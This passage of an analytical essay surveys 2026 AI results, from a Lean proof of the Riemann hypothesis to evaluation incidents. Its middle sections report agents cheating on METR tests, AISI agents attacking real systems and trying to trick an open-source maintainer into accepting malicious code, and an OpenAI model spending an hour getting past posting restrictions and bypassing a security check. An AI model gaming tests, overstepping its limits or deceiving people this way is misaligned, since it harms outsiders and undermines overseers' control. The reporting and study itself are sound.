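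That makes it useful evidence for the sufficiency claim. Drexler's account implies that people can achieve hard results by directing AI services, and here people working this way solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years. But nobody ran the comparison needed to test Gwern's argument, in which the same agents, with the same budget, would decide for themselves when to change problems and which ideas to share.

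Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The Navier–Stokes agents also received far more computing power as the work went on, but OpenAI's staff moved it to them from the other problems.

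## Unrequested actions in time-limited runs

OpenAI's staff gave the Navier–Stokes agents their extra computing power. In other 2026 runs, AI systems used means that nobody had offered them or that their instructions ruled out. These runs had an assigned task and an end, like the bounded runs in mathematics, but a system can do a lot before it reaches its time limit.

### Three time horizons for one model

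In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. This is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that it does not measure how long the model runs.

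The measurement failed because Sol cheated so often. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol obtained the expected answer instead of working it out. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts the cheating.

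| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The first may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The highest figure, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* converts to nearly seven working weeks, counts tasks that Sol did not solve as successes. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

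AlphaEvolve's programs exploited loose evaluators in a similar way. In both cases, a high score may reflect a loophole rather than strong problem-solving. This is less of a concern when a separate program checks a Lean proof against a fixed statement. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate describes a model's behavior in a particular test.

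### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Cheating on a software task usually makes only the measurement unreliable, but in July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents it was testing had taken action against people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

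In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity and has found no resulting harm.

AISI's counts imply large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
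| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. Most of the actions in its nine runs came from one agent's sustained effort, so the runs were not nine independent cases. That agent left public messages and accounts online, and later agents found and used them. An agent that can write to a public website can therefore leave notes for later runs, even if the scaffold stores nothing.

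AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards more drastic methods, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

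Anthropic (2026) found a much lower rate in a much larger search. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. Claude broke into real systems in three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic also counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI included failed attempts, and many of the 141,000 runs may have had no working internet connection.

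### The model behind the unit-distance proof

The internal OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture also acted against instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of the model, which the company designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post the results only on the company's Slack. It instead posted them on GitHub, where entrants to the public benchmark it was working on are supposed to post theirs.

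The model spent an hour getting past restrictions that should have kept it from posting. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. The post contained a real improvement. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A bounded run can therefore have effects after the system has stopped.

In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems and said openly that it was bypassing a security check. OpenAI paused internal access after such incidents. It had noticed that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the entire run. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

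Forgetting may explain why the model chose GitHub over Slack, but it poorly explains why the model spent an hour getting past a restriction. It doesn't explain the second case at all, because the model described what it was doing.

The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari (2026) groups this incident with AISI's in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

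### Overridden instructions or unclear limits

One reading is that training on long tasks with tools rewards a model for reaching its goal despite obstacles, and the model comes to treat an instruction in its way as another obstacle. As Carlsmith had warned, a model can do this without any aim that lasts beyond the run. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the person did not want.

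The best evidence for this reading comes from replays, in which researchers restart a model partway through a recorded run after changing some of the text in its context window. AISI changed the summary of Mythos 5's work to describe the target as a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out.

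The other reading is that the models pursued the task they had been given but misjudged which means it allowed, in tests with poorly defined limits. In Anthropic's four incidents, a setup mistake gave Claude internet access although the prompts said it had none, and no prompt specified which systems were off limits. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. If this reading is right, the incidents are little evidence about how a solver that can only write a proof would behave.

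Two of the incidents fit this reading fairly well. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and couldn't. By contrast, OpenAI's olympiad model could return "no answer" when stuck.

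Anthropic still calls the conduct reckless. It also found that Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. In replays of an incident in which Mythos 5 had accessed a real company's database, the model stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

The explanation may well differ between models. Anthropic later replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, Kumari reports. Three other models did so in 0–13%. A badly designed test can't explain this gap by itself, because the models faced similar conditions. In a simulation of one of Anthropic's own incidents, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. These results suggest that training can weaken the tendency, although 30% is still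 high and models may behave differently outside a simulation.

### Whether stronger models do it more often

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, unrequested actions should become more common as models get stronger. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* comes close to testing this. AISI used a language model to look for forbidden or out-of-scope actions in its cybersecurity tests, then checked this monitor's accuracy against cases people had identified. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs.

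The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The rates were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points, and the differences between the OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

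In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both can be true if Astra commits fewer small violations but more of this serious kind.

Even a fall in misbehaviour would be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less, because they might have learned to hide it. Asking the models is not a reliable check either, since in AISI's experiments the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The evidence so far doesn't show the steady rise that Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies, but it is too limited to refute that view.

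### The same problem with and without tools

A better test of the two interpretations would give the same model the same problem with and without tools. This would vary the actions available to the model, whereas the replays by AISI and Anthropic varied the information a model had about its target.

The test needs a rule that the model can break in either setting. Counting break-ins would not work, because a model that can only write text cannot break into anything. For example, researchers could choose a theorem that is easy to prove with a certain recent result and much harder without it, and forbid the model to use that result. In half the runs the model could only write text, and in the other half it would also have an isolated computer with a finished proof in a file it was forbidden to open.

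If the model used the forbidden result about as often in both settings, and also opened the file, that would favour the first reading, because the tendency to override instructions would be present even in a solver that only writes proofs. If it obeyed the rule when it could only write but opened the file when it had a computer, the problem would more likely lie in how it had learned to use tools or how it understood their limits. Repeating the runs with more explicit limits would help to separate these two explanations.

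The test would need a fair number of runs. At AISI's overall rate of 8.2%, a model would complete 40 independent runs without a violation about 3% of the time. Ten runs without a violation would be only weak evidence that a model avoids them.

OpenAI's long-running model allows only a rough version of this comparison. It produced a celebrated proof on one task and an unauthorized public post on another, but the tasks differed in their instructions as well as in the actions the model could take.

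### Limits on time and limits on means

A shorter time limit would not have been a practical way to prevent OpenAI's GitHub incident, because a limit long enough for research mathematics would also have left time for the post. The model needed an hour to get past the restrictions, while the average result in the company's October release took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

AISI's changes after its incident mostly limit what systems can do, and none of them shortens the runs. It is restricting internet access in its cybersecurity exercises, adding monitors that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, and checking that each task has a permitted solution. Epoch AI's Erdős test limited the systems' time and denied them internet access from the start.

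Strict limits on what an AI system may use or do are a small handicap in mathematics, where the output is a text and a model can do much of the work by writing. They get in the way more when the task requires outside resources. AISI had given its agents internet access partly so that they could download the tools they needed, and a system that orders laboratory supplies or repairs a company's software also has to act outside its own files.

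## People as holders of the research objective

Cutting a system off from the internet doesn't determine who decides what it works on. Research that takes longer than one run needs someone or something to keep it going, which involves at least five tasks: choosing the question, remembering what failed, judging which ideas are promising, deciding when the work is done, and explaining the result. When the Stanford professor sent Noam Brown the same problem after each new model came out, the two of them did nearly all of these tasks, and the models only attempted the proof. It is harder to tell who did which tasks for the most famous proof of 2026.

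### The hypothesis and the 17 million lines

In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other value of s except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

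The positions of these zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, and it is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Counting primes can't show that the estimate stays this accurate for ever larger numbers. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for the numbers up to x is less than √x × ln x / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. When x is a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the number of primes.

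On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, one of the two mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes dispute, released a proof in Lean with a four-page note on his website. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes it as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed jointly with Claude, and gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

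### Who did what between 6 October and 16 November

Alpöge chose the question before Anthropic or Claude existed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that in 2014, after graduating from Harvard, he told CNN Türk that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. He also thought the problem was worth attempting at a time when Terence Tao was suggesting that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

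The project may have started partly from OpenAI's work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, OpenAI's 6 October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros with a real part above some fixed number less than 1. The timeline in Alpöge's note starts on the same day with an entry called "Stepanov determinant". thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* describes this entry as an OpenAI announcement, but IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) treats the whole timeline as steps in Alpöge's own work with Claude. If thezvi is right, the project built on an idea from a rival company's model, and Alpöge or Claude had to recognise that the idea could be taken further.

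The entry's name refers to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if the polynomial is zero ten times over at each solution, the equation has at most 100 solutions. The method relies on differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

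Alpöge writes that he guided the work to a setting where a similar trick might succeed. A chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, would replace the repeated zeros. Claude then proposed making the chain √X lifts long for a sum over the primes up to X.

A simplified calculation shows why this length makes sense. Suppose a chain's benefit is proportional to its length m and the total penalty is X + m², so that the error in the prime sum is at most (X + m²)/m. For X = 1,000,000, a chain of 100 lifts limits the error to 10,100, and so does a chain of 10,000. A chain of 1,000, the square root of a million, limits it to 2,000. The best length is therefore √X, and the resulting error is also on the order of √X, which is roughly what the Riemann hypothesis requires.

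Alpöge wrote that there were "tens" of such contributions and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In a footnote, he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that his description of them relies on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". He can hardly have steered those parts in detail. Ernest Ryu, by contrast, caught ChatGPT's errors himself when he solved his optimization problem. Evidently, a person can hold a project's objective without being able to follow its central steps, as long as something else checks them.

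Who kept track of the failed attempts is less clear. Head Topics describes a period around 20 October when Alpöge and Claude were trying various methods, and a breakthrough on 15 November when they combined several. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude compiled the timeline, so the model probably had access to some record of the work. Whether Claude helped hold the research objective depends on whether it searched that record to choose the next attempt or relied on Alpöge to remind it of earlier ones.

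The only source for all of this is one participant. Anthropic declined to comment to Hindustan Times. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the published documents don't include a procedure the public could repeat. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name the version of Claude.

Lean could check whether the proof was complete, but people had to decide whether and when to publish it. Late on 15 November, Alpöge sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a message that began "Hypothetically". The company was about to list its shares, and Alpöge announced the proof the day after trading began. He called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive.

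### What the checkers certified

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the communities' announcement of "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

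Checking whether the formal statement expressed the intended claim was unusually easy here, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

A bug in Lean's checker is also an unlikely explanation, because several independent programs accepted the proof. One of them, con-leche, checked it in about three minutes and has itself been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. In case the original files contained something malicious, the checkers used an exported copy of the proof that could not run any of the original code. Andrew Sutherland, who had refused to take OpenAI's account of its October results on trust, found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

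The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. As with Navier–Stokes, the institute would have to wait at least two years after publication before awarding the prize.

### A proof that people could not read

Alpöge published no proof in ordinary language. His note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later said this was a joke. He was more serious when he called the Lean code "full of garbage", although it compiled.

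*An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Tao as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He compared the work to strip-mining, which leaves the landscape barren. The article also cites William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, which argues that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not when they meet a quota of theorems. Tao had said in March, in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. A proof that nobody understands may contain such a connection, but nobody could use it.

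But a theorem can be useful even if its proof is obscure. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization. If the proof is correct, the results that depend only on the versions it covers now hold unconditionally. The limit of 1.1 million on the error for the first trillion numbers also holds whether or not anyone understands the theta lifts. The mathematician Hector Pasten hopes for much more, "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics, but only from a proof that is understood as well as correct.

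Understanding may also come later than the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, made with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and was written mainly for readability. The other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Both prove the same main results as the original, so most of its length had little to do with the difficulty of the argument.

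Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing an explanation for mathematicians with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still lacked a readable proof for several steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he has broken the core argument into 15 steps. It also describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing for these, and people have not yet fully reviewed them.

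Tao's complaint was fair when he made it, but these efforts suggest that it may not remain true for long. They also show that AI can do much of the work of explaining a proof. It still needs people to finish that work, because an explanation succeeds only when a reader understands it, and Lean can check only that a shorter proof is still valid.

Other people have started choosing the next questions. On 29 November, the start-up Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to other zeta functions. Its version assumes three outside results, and someone still has to confirm that these match the theorems Axiom cites. Once Alpöge had published his proof, the wider research no longer depended on him or on Claude's sessions.

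### Projects with less human direction

Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so people chose the question and then did little until the answer arrived. People were more involved in some of Anthropic's earlier projects, though less than in Alpöge's collaboration.

In July, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested that Alpöge try the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a transformation made of polynomials can be undone by another. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the football World Cup final, and Alpöge posted a disproof that several independent mathematicians have since verified. Mathew may have needed only a moment to make the suggestion, but he picked a famous problem that a model could solve. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so it didn't have to judge which one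 a model could solve.

In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The run used 60 subagents and went through 650 failed ideas, while people offered little more than encouragement, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. The run increased the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis, but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Anthropic calls the improvement an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write a paper on the finding and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then checked it.

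In this run, Claude recognised that a result was valuable although it wasn't the one Anthropic had asked for, which is part of judging what is promising. This goes further than the OpenAI run, where only outside readers noticed that the proof also solved a harder problem.

The August run and Alpöge's project tackled the same problem, and only Alpöge's project, which had an expert's guidance, solved it. This is weak evidence that Alpöge's guidance made the difference, because the two may have used different versions of Claude and OpenAI published its quasi-Riemann proof between them.

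The same month, a small team at Anthropic had Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities or gave encouragement. Claude agents working in parallel wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them. Anthropic reports that the run took eleven days, and the agents pursued one goal throughout with very little supervision. But mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents did not have to find out whether a whole approach was hopeless, as they might with an open problem.

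A record of the AI's work can also leave out what people did beforehand. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people had already chosen the question, collected evidence and judged the system worth studying, but a log of Claude's run might show only a quick discovery.

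### Whether anyone has handed the role over

People chose the question in each of these projects. That does not show that models lack persistent objectives, because hardly anyone has given a model the chance to pursue one. People may have chosen the questions because the models could not, because the models have no tendency to pursue goals of their own, or simply because companies organise the work that way.

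The evidence on ability is mixed. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on good ideas within hours. But the August run continued through hundreds of failures, and agents that had a score to improve did about as well without a human idea as with one.

Testing ability on records of finished projects could take fewer resources than running new ones. For example, researchers could cut off the record of Alpöge's work at 20 October and ask a model that has never seen the proof to choose the next direction. If it often picked the one that led to the breakthrough, his guidance was probably replaceable. If it rarely did, that would be some evidence that his judgement mattered, although other directions might have worked too. The test would need records from many projects, including failed ones, because a model might otherwise score well by favouring ambitious ideas.

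Researchers could test whether a model would pursue a goal without being asked by giving it an unsolved problem, letting the run end in failure and keeping its notes. Over the following weeks, they could assign it unrelated tasks while giving it access to the notes and spare computing time. If it returned to the old problem unprompted, it would be treating that problem as an objective that outlasted the run. If it never did so in 100 independent trials, the true rate of returning would probably be below about 3%. This would support the view that the persistence in a project like Alpöge's comes from the person. It would not prove that the model has no such goal, because training may also have taught it to stick to its assigned task.

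OpenAI's plans suggest that the present division of work may not last. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

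The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Whether people still set that system's priorities will matter more for the separation claim than how long it can work.
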